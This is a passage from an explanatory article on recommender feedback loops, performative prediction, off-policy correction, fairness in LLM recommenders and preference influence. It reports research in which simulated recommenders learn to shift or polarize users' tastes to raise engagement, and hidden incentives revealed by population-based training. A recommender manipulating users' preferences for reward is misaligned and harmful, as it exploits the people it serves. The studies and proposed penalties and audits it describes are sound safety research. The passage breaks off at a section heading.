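New items constantly test the second assumption. X's 2025 code contains a filter that removes posts older than 48 hours, so nearly everything it ranks is new. Ranking new posts usually works because today's football post resembles last week's, but a sudden war or a new disease has no such precedent. Machine-made content causes a different problem. A model may have learned that long, polished posts come from careful authors, but programs can now produce such posts at almost no cost. *MLPs are Efficient Distilled Generative Recommenders*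 (2026) measures how well a recommender handles new items by testing it on those that first appeared in the last 20% or 10% of the recorded period. This test covers ordinary new items, but not a kind of item that nobody had made before.

When a platform changes its algorithm, evidence about the old version may no longer apply. Bekavac and Mayer cite 2023 weights under which a reply on X counted as much as 27 likes, whereas in August 2026 it counted as much as ten. They also found that X's release still contains 2023 code that the 2025 system no longer runs, so anyone who studied those parts would be describing an outdated ranker. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits and got significantly different overall findings, though poor documentation of the original methods made exact comparison difficult. Even if the objective stays the same, a stronger optimiser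 selects items with more extreme scores, which are the most likely to be wrong (Goodhart's law).

Fortune (2026) reported in January that TikTok's new American joint venture would retrain its recommender using only US data. Within days, users were complaining about their feeds, and Asia Financial's *American Users Ditch TikTok US Over Privacy, Censorship Fears* quotes one whose feed had changed from philosophy and niche art to sport and winter storms. Daily uninstalls rose by almost 150%. However, a data-centre outage was disrupting the app at the time, and many users objected to its privacy policy. Four months later, Senator Markey's office criticised the company for disclosing little about the retraining, including its timeline and status. The users' complaints therefore can't be used to judge the effects of retraining, because it may not have started.

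### How early luck becomes lasting advantage

Platforms usually respond to all these changes by retraining the recommender, but it then learns from data that its earlier version helped to produce. Suppose two songs are equally good, so listeners are equally likely to click on whichever one they see. Each song starts with one click. The platform shows each listener one song, and a song's chance of being shown equals its share of all clicks so far.

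If song A gets the next click, it has two clicks out of three, so the platform shows it to two-thirds of listeners. That makes A more likely to get the following click too. The shares eventually settle, but chance alone determines where, and every split is equally likely. In half of all cases, one song ends up with more than three-quarters of the audience. If the platform always showed the leader instead, the song that got the first extra click would be shown to every listener from then on.

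More clicks make the split more stable without correcting the mistake. The platform could find out that the two songs are equally good by dividing each song's clicks by how often it was shown, but only if the platform keeps showing both.

*Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) reproduced the effect in a simulated social network where users reacted at random. When the system ranked posts by popularity, the correlation between a post's reactions in its first ten hours and its later visibility was 0.98. Under another ranking rule, posts left the recommendations before reactions could build up, and early reactions gave no such advantage.

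Real data show a similar pattern. A 2016 analysis of Twitter's "Who to Follow" feature, cited in *COPF* (2026), found that recommending friends of friends increased inequality in popularity. For online shopping, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found that repeatedly retraining most types of recommender concentrated purchases on fewer items. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, add that individuals may still consume a wider range of things. This can happen if everyone branches out to the same things. A platform that measured only the variety in each person's feed would therefore miss the concentration.

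The loop affects users as well as items. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes how a model that is less accurate for a group of users gives them less relevant recommendations, so they engage less. The next version of the model then has even less data about them. On RedNote, such a loop could have turned a few weeks of poor predictions about the Americans into a lasting disadvantage.

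### When a model changes the data it learns from

A prediction is performative if making it changes the outcome. A prediction that a song will be popular can help make it popular, because the platform ranks the song near the top and more people play it. Other predictions turn out wrong because people act on them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of an app that predicts a road will be quick, after which so many drivers take the road that it jams.

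Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, turned this idea into a mathematical framework. Let θ stand for a model's settings, D(θ) for the data that people produce when that model is running, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's error on one record z. Each retraining uses the data from the current model θₜ:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θₜ)

A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because no other model has a lower error on the data that this one produces.

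One of their examples, a biased coin, can be recast as a music service. Suppose half the users are jazz fans. Left alone, 70% of the fans and 30% of the others would play a jazz album. The service forecasts a share of 0.5 + θ for the fans and 0.5 − θ for the others. It places the album according to the forecast, which changes the share of fans who play it to

0.7 + 0.2θ

and changes the others' share by the same amount in the opposite direction. A first model with θ = 0.2 forecasts 70% for the fans, but its own influence raises the true figure to 74%. Retraining sets θ to 0.24, which raises the figure to 74.8%. The process settles at θ = 0.25, where the service forecasts 75% and 75% of the fans play the album.

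Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

ε measures how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. The curvature γ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best one, and β measures how strongly a change in the data alters the slope of the error. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the jazz example, ε is 0.2 and β/γ is 1, so each round removes four-fifths of the remaining distance.

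When the condition fails, retraining may never reach a stable model. In another of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between forecasting 1 and 0 forever.

### Why stable need not mean good

At the stable point, the service's forecasts are exactly right, but only about users it has already influenced. The gap between the two groups has grown from 40 to 50 percentage points, and the forecasting error does not reflect this.

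Reducing the error further would widen the gap. Perdomo and colleagues call a model optimal if it has the lowest error on the data it produces itself, which in this example means θ = 0.33. The service would then forecast 83% for the fans, of whom about 77% would play the album. Although these forecasts are exaggerated, their average squared error is 0.183, lower than the 0.188 at the stable point, because people are easier to predict when their chance of playing the album is closer to 0% or 100%. A model that is optimal in this sense may leave users no better off.

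Retraining can also make a platform worse off by its own standards. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that the stable point can be the worst model available. In a case with the same mathematics as their example, a platform gives local news a prominence θ between 0 and 1. The audience for local news is z = 0.75θ, and the platform's benefit is θz − θ²/2, where the second term accounts for the space used. For a fixed audience z, the best prominence is z, so each retraining sets prominence equal to the latest audience.

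| Stage | Prominence | Audience | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After one retraining | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| After two retrainings | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Eventually | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each step is the right response to the current audience but shrinks that audience further. Miller and colleagues propose first estimating how the model changes the data, then choosing a model that accounts for those changes. For local news, this would mean trying each of several levels of prominence long enough to see how the audience changes.

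Newer theory relaxes the original assumptions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows the data to depend on the entire history of models, just as people's listening habits depend on every playlist a music service has offered them. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) drops the requirement that similar models produce similar data, and looks for a stable mixture of models. In the alternating example, the platform could switch at random between forecasts of 0.5 and 0.499. Half the outcomes would then be 0 and half 1, and no single forecast would do much better on those data than this mixture.

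These are mathematical results, and there is still little evidence from real feeds. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on simulated credit scoring. Their convergence proof also requires an error with a single well-defined minimum, which the large neural networks in today's rankers generally lack. The framework is more useful for explaining how retraining can mislead a platform than for predicting when a particular feed will stabilize.

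### Exploring and correcting the records

The simplest remedy for early luck is exploration, showing some items to learn about them rather than because they score well. If the platform first showed each of the two songs until it had ten clicks, the chance that one would end up with more than three-quarters of the audience would fall from 50% to about 2%. If one viewer in twenty clicks, this takes about 400 showings for two songs, and a large platform receives far more new items than it could test this way. Users also have to see the weaker items, and an attacker's post gets a trial audience too. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (2025) tries to reduce these drawbacks by comparing creators directly, but its model assumes that users' views of quality stay the same.

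Platforms can also correct old records for what the ranker chose to show. Joachims, London and colleagues (2021), in *Recommendations as treatments*, explain the standard method, inverse propensity scoring. To estimate how a new ranker π would have performed, it uses n records from the old ranker π₀:

estimated value = (1/n) Σ rᵢ × π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)

where rᵢ is the user's reaction, and the fraction compares how likely each ranker was to show item aᵢ in situation xᵢ. Reactions to items that the old ranker rarely showed therefore count for more.

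Suppose a streaming service suggested a superhero film on 900 visits and a thriller on 100. Viewers watched the superhero film 540 times (60%) and the thriller 80 times (80%), for an overall watch rate of 62%. A new ranker would suggest the thriller on 80% of visits and the superhero film on the other 20%. The service can estimate the new ranker's watch rate from the existing records, without showing viewers its suggestions. It weights each record by the new ranker's probability of making that suggestion divided by the old ranker's. Each thriller record gets a weight of 0.8/0.1 = 8, and each superhero record gets 0.2/0.9 = 0.22. The estimated watch rate is (80 × 8 + 540 × 0.22)/1,000, or 76%.

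The method requires an old ranker with some randomness and a record of the probabilities it used. Its estimates also become erratic when those probabilities are small. If the old ranker had shown the thriller once in a thousand visits, that single record would have a weight of 800, and the estimate would be 92% if the viewer watched it and 12% if not. Limiting the weights makes the estimate steadier but biased, and weighting cannot help with an item that the old ranker never showed.

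Correction therefore helps most when the ranker changes. It assumes that people would still react as they did in the records, so it cannot show how newcomers or a sudden news event would change those reactions. It also treats each record separately, so it misses effects that build up over time. According to *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), tests on fixed data cannot show how a loop amplifies bias. Krauth (2022), in *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems*, built simulated environments to compare such tests with what happens once a recommender starts influencing its users.

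### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises average error, which favours large groups. Distributionally robust training instead minimises the error under the worst of several possible conditions, such as the error for the worst-served group:

choose θ to minimise the largest of L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …

where each L is one group's average error.

| | Error for group 1 | Error for group 2 | Average if group 2 is 10% of users | Average if group 2 is 40% of users |
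|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Ordinary training would choose model A when the second group is small. Robust training chooses B, which also has the lower average error once the second group exceeds a quarter of users. Until then, B doubles the majority's error in exchange for protection in case the second group grows.

*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) applies a related idea to recommenders that generate their suggestions. Its method looks for relationships that hold across different conditions, and the paper reports an average improvement of 24% over other methods when the test data come from a different period. *ELBO_TDS* (2025) instead trains the model on data altered to imitate changes over time. It reports gains in live tests and on recorded data,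 but the alterations only approximate the changes a platform will face.

Robust training also gives small groups a lot of influence over the model. If a platform treated the 300 new accounts as a separate group, the model's errors on them could determine what the whole model learns. That would help if the accounts belonged to real refugees whom the system had served badly. But if one operator ran the accounts and made them react unpredictably, the platform would make everyone else's recommendations worse to reduce an error that it could never remove.

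### Monitoring and gradual release

Services usually monitor for drift by comparing forecasts with what users then do, and raising an alarm when the two diverge. This can catch a sudden change in the population or the news. It would raise no alarm about the jazz listeners, because forecasts at a stable point match the behaviour they helped to cause. To notice the widening gap, the service would have to keep a comparison group whose albums it placed at random, which would give those users worse recommendations.

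A platform can limit the damage from a bad change by releasing it to a few users first. Joachims and colleagues call such controlled tests the gold standard, but note that they take days or weeks, require production-ready software and may give people a worse service during the test.

Small releases also miss effects that depend on the whole platform. Suppose the local news platform tests a prominence of 0.75 on 1% of its users, and its audience depends on its general reputation for local news. The audience stays at 0.75 during the test, so the measured benefit rises from 0.25 to 0.28. After full release, the audience shrinks and the benefit falls to 0.14. Releasing the change to whole cities one at a time would reveal more of this effect, though comparing cities is less precise than comparing individuals. Longer tests can also reveal effects that short tests miss. At Facebook, a feed that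 looked better after a month proved worse after two years.

### Moving a safeguard to a language model

A safeguard may depend on details of the ranker that change when the ranker is replaced. Li and Gao note that X replaced its prediction model in January 2026 but kept the weighted sum. The large negative weight on reports protects users only if the model correctly estimates the probability of a report. If a new model gave estimates half as high, the penalty would halve even though the weight stayed the same. A platform would have to recheck these estimates after every model change.

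Another common safeguard hides authors' identities from the ranker to prevent discrimination. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, tested whether this works with language models. They used 10,000 posts by 1,000 X users whose age, race, politics and other characteristics they knew from a survey. Models from three companies repeatedly chose ten posts out of 100, sometimes seeing only the text.

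Even then, the models' selections overrepresented authors aged 65 and over by 3.5 percentage points on average, and all three models underrepresented Black authors, by 1.6 to 2.7 points. One reason is that the models disproportionately selected posts about news and social issues, which made up 48.7% of posts by the oldest authors but only 15.3% of posts by those aged 18 to 24. Differences in topic, length, tone and similar features explained part of the imbalance, but most of the associations with demographic groups remained after Pagan and colleagues adjusted for these features.

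Telling the models who had written each post changed little. Showing them likes and follower counts generally made the imbalances larger. Asking for controversial posts produced about three times as much imbalance as asking for engaging or popular ones. Hiding authors' identities is therefore not enough to make a language model's choices neutral. But Pagan and colleagues did not run a conventional ranker on the same posts, so the experiment cannot show that language models are worse.

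A more direct test of transfer involves a tool that removes information such as gender from a model's internal representation of a user. The tool repeatedly finds a direction in the numbers that reveals the attribute and erases it. Researchers have used it widely on older language representations. *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (2026) reports that it leaves some bias in recommenders built on large language models, because these can also pick up the attribute from patterns that no single direction captures.

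New safeguards can use language models' ability to follow instructions. In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) found that telling a model to be fair improved fairness between groups of users by up to 74%, with similar accuracy, but sometimes made it favour particular groups too much. *Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining* (2026) instead identifies the training examples that cause a bias and removes their estimated influence from the finished model. Both papers report laboratory tests. The best evidence would come from following one safeguard through a change of ranker on a live platform, which none of this work does. Outsiders could hardly do this on X while the prompts and weights of its language model remain secret.

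### People who volunteer and people affected

Human judgments can also come from an unrepresentative group. Suppose half of 1,000 parents object to a video about vaccines. If 10% of the objectors volunteer to rate it but only 2% of the others do, the platform gets ratings from 50 objectors and 10 others, so objectors make up 83% of the raters. Collecting more ratings in the same way would not correct this imbalance.

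The remedy is similar to the correction for old records, and divides each group's number of ratings by its probability of volunteering. This gives 50/0.1 = 500 objectors and 10/0.02 = 500 others, which is the true split. However, a ranker can record the probability of showing a film, but nobody records the probability that a parent will volunteer. Platforms can adjust for age or country, but this does not help if objectors and others have the same mix of ages and countries. Surveying randomly chosen users is better, though some will not answer, and no survey of users reaches a neighbour who never opens the app but could catch measles.

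The pool of people available to survey also changes with the system. If 70 of 100 users are satisfied and 20 of the dissatisfied ones leave, satisfaction among the rest rises from 70% to 87.5%, although nobody's experience has improved. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which current and potential users both react to an app's predictions. In the worst case, current users behave as the model predicts while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks most accurate to its designers when it is least informative about everyone else. Platforms could reduce the risk by surveying people who have left and people who never joined, since both groups are missing from the records that most recommenders learn from.

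## When the system changes what users want

People who stay on a platform can change too, partly because of what its feed shows them. This effect on what users want is called preference influence. It happens when a recommended video gets a teenager interested in playing chess, or when a feed convinces a man that vaccines are a plot. Retraining can cause such changes by accident, as it did with the jazz album. A system that plans ahead can also do better on its objective by causing them.

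### Why influence can pay

Suppose a platform can give a user one of two feeds. Feed A matches the user's current tastes and produces 0.5 units of engagement per session. Feed B spends the first ten sessions on videos the user likes less, which produce 0.3 units per session. Those videos shift the user's taste towards something easier to supply, such as celebrity quarrels, and every later session produces 0.8 units.

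| Sessions | Total for feed A | Total for feed B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 16 | 8 | 7.8 |
| 17 | 8.5 | 8.6 |
| 50 | 25 | 35 |

A system that maximises engagement over ten sessions chooses A, and one that maximises it over fifty chooses B. The second system can learn to change users' tastes without anyone programming it to, because B's sequence of videos produces more engagement in the end.

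If later rewards are discounted by a factor γ and there is no fixed end, feed B has the higher total discounted reward when γ¹⁰ is above 0.4, that is, when γ is above about 0.91. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95 would therefore make the system switch from A to B.

Some tastes are easier to please than others. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that a platform may have more content for some tastes, and that people with strong preferences may engage more than people with mild ones. A system rewarded for predicting clicks also gets more reward when users become more predictable.

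Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, turned this into a general framework. Reinforcement learning normally assumes one fixed reward function. They instead write the reward as R_θ, where θ stands for the person's current state of mind, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Each action a can change both the outside situation s and θ. A recommender that adds up clicks as they happen maximises

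Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ)

so the person who judges each session is the person whom the earlier sessions helped to produce. For a simple class of cases with two states of mind and no way back, they prove that influence becomes the best strategy over a long enough horizon if it raises the long-run average reward. In the example above, 0.8 is more than 0.5, so the cost of the first ten sessions stops mattering eventually.

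### Incentives that training can reveal

Designers might try to avoid the problem by rewarding a system only for immediate results. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether this works for algorithms that can improve their results by changing their own future data, for instance by driving away users who are hard to predict. The paper calls the incentive to change the data hidden if the algorithm does not act on it, and looks for changes in training that reveal it.

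One of their tests is a game that a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the learner's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. A learner that maximises only the current round should never cooperate, just as a shortsighted recommender should never give up a click today to change a user's taste. Learners with ordinary training almost always passed the test.

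Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations the learners often cooperated, although each one still optimised only the current round. The copying step favoured learners that had cooperated earlier and were now benefiting from it.

Q-learning, a common method, failed without copying. In three of five runs it cooperated 80–90% of the time, even with γ set to 0. It tended to repeat its moves, so a cooperative move often coincided with the bonus from an earlier one, and Q-learning wrongly credited the bonus to the current move.

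The researchers also built a toy news recommender. Showing an article always increased a simulated user's interest in its topic, and users returned more often if the top article interested them. In 20 trials, population-based training with 20 learners produced more accurate predictions sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. The extra change appeared only once accuracy exceeded 60%, which suggests that weaker learners could not find the shortcut of changing users.

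A remedy called context swapping moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any later benefit from its actions goes to another learner. This nearly eliminated the problem in most of the simple tests but did not work well in the news recommender. The simulation's rules guaranteed that articles would change users, so the experiment can only show how much the training method added to that change.

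### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, which they first circulated in 2021, define the problem with causal influence diagrams. These are charts whose arrows run from causes to effects. In a recommender, one path to reward is the intended one:

recommendation → click → reward

Another passes through the user's interests, which the system cannot observe directly:

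recommendation → user's interests → later click → reward

User tampering is learnable if the system can increase its expected reward by changing users' interests. The system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect interests. This definition does not require the system to have intentions. It also covers changes that users welcome, so meeting it does not establish that the influence is harmful.

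Kasirzadeh and Evans explain why the second path is hard to block. Suppose Alice and Bob each click on three articles about student politics, Alice because she likes politics and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. Their records are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Clicks therefore depend on hidden interests, and a recommender is useful only because it can learn from that dependence. Several proposed solutions to the related problem of an AI system tampering with its own reward function assume that no such dependence exists.

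They then simulated a system that recommends 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There were five types of user. A strongly left-wing user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. Seeing posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click on posts from their own, up to a maximum of 75%. The researchers trained the system with Q-learning and ran it 10,000 times with each type of user.

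The system used roughly the first quarter of the posts to learn what left-wing users liked. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half it returned to left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarize the centrist user, and mostly recommended what that user already preferred. The same three phases appeared with four users who were not part of its training.

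The calculation is similar to the one for feed B. Each right-wing post shown to the strongly left-wing user loses the system 0.3 expected clicks. If eight such posts raised that user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts from 40% to 75%, the system would recover the 2.4 lost clicks within seven left-wing posts.

A much simpler program, which recommended posts at random ten times and then kept to the most successful source, earned a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more concerning, because the learner repeatedly settled on polarizing users when it could have done about as well without that strategy. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the random phase also showed users some opposing posts, which polarized them a little. The simulation's rule that opposing posts polarize users is a simplified version of findings about real social media users. The simulation can't show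 whether a real feed gives its ranker such a dependable way to polarize people.

### Predicting shifts and penalising them

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed checking a recommender for unwanted influence before releasing it. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model estimates the preferences that would explain each choice, then simulates how those preferences would change under a feed nobody has used yet.

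"Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems" defines a set of "safe shifts" to decide which preference changes are a cause for concern. It uses two: preferences that stay as they were at the start, and preferences that develop under random recommendations, which are meant to approximate how preferences would change without a recommender. It then scores the recommended items by how much the user would have valued them under each safe shift. If a feed has turned a keen gardener into a gambling fan, gambling videos score well on current preferences but badly on the original ones. A penalised recommender maximises the sum of the scores under current preferences and both safe shifts.

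| Score | Short horizon | Long horizon | Short horizon with penalty | Long horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system earned the most engagement, but users would have disliked its choices by their original standards. The penalty largely prevented this, but it cut engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30% that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. A company that now uses a short-horizon system would lose only about 8% by switching to the penalized one.

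Those results come from a system that trained directly on the simulated users. A real platform would probably have to train on its model's predictions instead, to avoid experimenting on people. With this training, the penalised system still scored 15.52 in total and the unpenalised one only 3.36, but the model estimated the unpenalised system's score at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. The model's estimates ranked the two systems correctly, but a platform that looked at only one of them could badly underestimate the danger.

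The simulation favoured the method in some ways. It made users with certain preferences more predictable, which gave the long-horizon system something to exploit. The method also needs an assumption about how people choose given their preferences, though it tolerated some error in that assumption. Because it treats preferences as whatever explains a person's immediate choices, it could miss a change in their long-term goals.

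### Evidence from deployed systems

*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) looked for influence in Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018, using a measure called Barrier-to-Exit. For each user and category, such as thrillers, the measure calculates a normal range of interest from past ratings. When someone moves from above that range to below it, the measure adds up the interest their ratings showed in between. A high total is supposed to mean the person had to do more to show the system that their taste had changed.

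After adjusting for how much people rated, the measure grew by about 1.8% a year, or 43% over the whole period. But the study covered only about 50,000 very active users out of some 15 million, and it left out anyone whose taste never changed, although those might be the people a recommender had trapped. Amazon's recommendations also depend more on browsing and purchases than on ratings. The study had no comparison group of people without recommendations, and Rystrøm accepts that it found no "smoking gun".

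People's tastes may also narrow when a recommender has little influence on them. Rystrøm cites a 2014 study of the film site MovieLens, which found a small decline in the variety of films recommended to users. The decline was smaller for users who followed the recommendations than for those who did not. By contrast, *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) finds in a mathematical model that aggressively recommending certain items makes users prefer a narrower range. This shows that a recommender can narrow tastes, but the MovieLens results suggest that a comparison group is essential for telling whether a particular one has done so.

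*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment on a major short-video platform that ran a campaign of videos in which celebrities urged people to go to sleep. The platform gave these videos a higher ranking score between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random group of users. During the campaign week, this group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its total use by 2.18%. Use remained higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

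Luo and colleagues attribute this to missing data rather than a change in tastes. In their account, the system had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The campaign produced that data, and later feeds contained more celebrity content. Changes in which categories people saw afterwards support this account. But nobody can observe tastes directly, so the campaign may also have created some new fans.

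A lasting change in behaviour after a change in the feed isn't enough to show that the system influenced users' preferences, because the system may instead have learned something about them. An immediate effect can also occur without a change in preferences. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) reports a field experiment in which recommendations increased consumption by more than exposure alone would, possibly because people learned that an item was worth trying.

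Better evidence would probably have to come from the companies. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that outsiders can rarely access the systems, and that companies have little incentive to produce proof of manipulation that might become public. There is good evidence that recommendations change what people do, but none of these studies shows that a deployed system has learned to change people's tastes to increase its own reward.

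### Which version of a person should decide

Even perfect data would not determine which influence is acceptable. In an example from Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, Bob does not want to see conspiracy videos, but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points for the first video and gains 100 for each later one because Bob has changed, so its total score is positive from the third video onwards. Bob would object to this influence beforehand but defend it afterwards.

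The numbers alone are not enough to tell who is right. If the videos were swimming lessons for someone afraid of water, the first might be just as unpleasant and the later ones just as welcome, but most people would approve. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right objective may depend on facts missing from the mathematical description. They compare eight possible objectives and find a weakness in each.

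| Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| The person at the end | Ignores the original Bob's objections completely |
| The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences, even ones the person would outgrow |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Cannot improve on that path, and may still cause unwanted influence |
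| The person at each moment, if the system leaves the development of preferences unchanged | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| The person now, ignoring the future | Can reward clickbait |
| One version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose that version |
| Every version the person could become | Often permits only doing nothing |

The last objective allows influence only if every possible version of the person prefers the result to having no system. A language course might pass, because the person would be glad of it both as a beginner and as a fluent speaker, but Bob's videos would fail. This is the safest of the eight objectives, but on contested subjects there may be nothing that every version of a person would accept.

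### Keeping to the shift that would occur anyway

A less strict approach is to let people change as they would have without the recommender, but it is difficult to find out how they would have changed. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) like the idea of penalising the wrong kind of shift but object to using random recommendations to define a natural shift. If 70% of a site's videos were about football, a random feed would consist mostly of football, so a growing taste for football would count as natural. In Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulation, random recommendations also moved people's preferences, in the opposite direction from the feeds that maximised engagement.

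Other baselines have similar problems. A chronological feed favours people who post often, and a feed chosen by the user's friends favours the friends' interests. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that no design is neutral, because every design makes some actions easier and others harder. They want limits on how AI systems influence the way preferences develop. A cap on how far a feed may move people from a baseline could prevent extreme changes even if the baseline is imperfect, but someone would have to choose both the cap and the baseline.

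Natural changes can also be bad for people. A lonely user might become more withdrawn without any recommender, and a rule that protects the natural path would count it as a deviation if a feed helped them make friends. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health campaigns deliberately shape preferences about things like fairness and smoking, and that many people consider this legitimate. A platform has a weaker claim to do the same, because it profits from the result and nobody elected it.

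Even a perfect baseline would not remove all unwanted influence. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper describes Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that judges its actions by the preferences he would naturally have had encourages him to become a poet, then keeps him a poet even though he is unhappy.

### Short horizons

A system that optimizes only for the next click has no incentive to choose feed B. It also cannot carry out any influence that takes several steps to learn. However, it will always choose clickbait, which gets more clicks now but makes users distrust the feed later. A system with a longer horizon could take that distrust into account. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

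A short horizon does not prevent accidental influence either. In the 2022 simulation, the short-horizon system moved users' preferences in the same direction as the long-horizon one, but less strongly.

Companies may also bring long horizons back without meaning to. Suppose engineers train several rankers to predict the next click, test each for six months and keep the one with the best user retention. This resembles the population-based training that made shortsighted learners cooperate. A ranker that happens to make its users easier to retain is more likely to be selected, even though its training never rewarded that. An auditor checking whether a ranker is shortsighted would therefore have to examine how the company selects its models as well as how it trains them.

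Users can try to limit a recommender's influence on their opinions by using the platform less. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models opinions on a scale from −1 to 1, where steady use moves a person part of the way towards the recommended content. Someone who starts at 0.2 and sees content at 0.8 might settle at 0.35. Gradually using the platform less returns their opinion to 0.2, but they eventually stop using it altogether. As a compromise, they can cut back only enough to keep their opinion within a chosen distance of where it started, such as 0.1.

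*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) extends this to people whose friends also influence them, and identifies conditions under which they prefer to adapt their use even though they see less content. To adapt, users need to notice that their opinions are drifting, but someone whose opinion has moved slightly each week may believe they have always held their current view.

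### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin argue that only the user can distinguish welcome influence from unwelcome. They want systems to learn meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, one of the researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A feed that only predicted clicks would never show that person a mushroom recipe, but one that took this wish into account might introduce a few.

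People also care how they change. They may be happy to develop a new interest by reading about it, but object if a company produces the same interest through repetition. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system which could predict the effect of a recommendation should ask for consent first, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. The system could also show users what it has inferred about them. Someone wrongly labelled a fan of 1970s musicals after a few clicks could then correct the mistake before musicals fill their feed.

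No recommender can yet reliably predict how a single post will change someone, and people would soon tire of being asked to consent to each one. Asking them about the general direction they want seems more practical. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* suggests that Meta could ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and take the answer into account. A system could then treat a large gap between the answer and actual use as a warning. Most people never use a feed's controls, so a platform would have to ask them directly.

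Answers given at different times can conflict. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant obeys the first request, it overrules what she wants now, but if it obeys the second, it fails her in the situation she planned for. A waiting period before such a reversal takes effect might help if she has a passing craving, but not if she has really changed her mind.

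A system could also change people's meta-preferences, their wishes about how their preferences change. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender might shape these first and then satisfy them with the user's full consent. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but say nobody knows how easily a system could change them. Even a well-meant question has some effect on preferences. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment when told how many patients survive, but not when told how many die, although the odds were identical.

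A platform could measure part of this problem by randomly assigning users to two different feeds for a year and asking them, before and after, how they would like their interests to change. If the two groups' answers diverged, the feeds would have shaped the wishes that were supposed to guide them. The platform would then have reason not to treat users' consent as proof that its influence was harmless, though it still wouldn't know which group's answers to follow.

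## Side effects on creators and society, and how to detect them

Randomly assigning people to two feeds for a year can show how each feed changes its users. It cannot reveal a change that reaches both groups, such as a fall in the number of good videos creators make. Users' clicks and survey answers won't reveal it either, because people react only to what they are shown.

### How creators respond to a ranking

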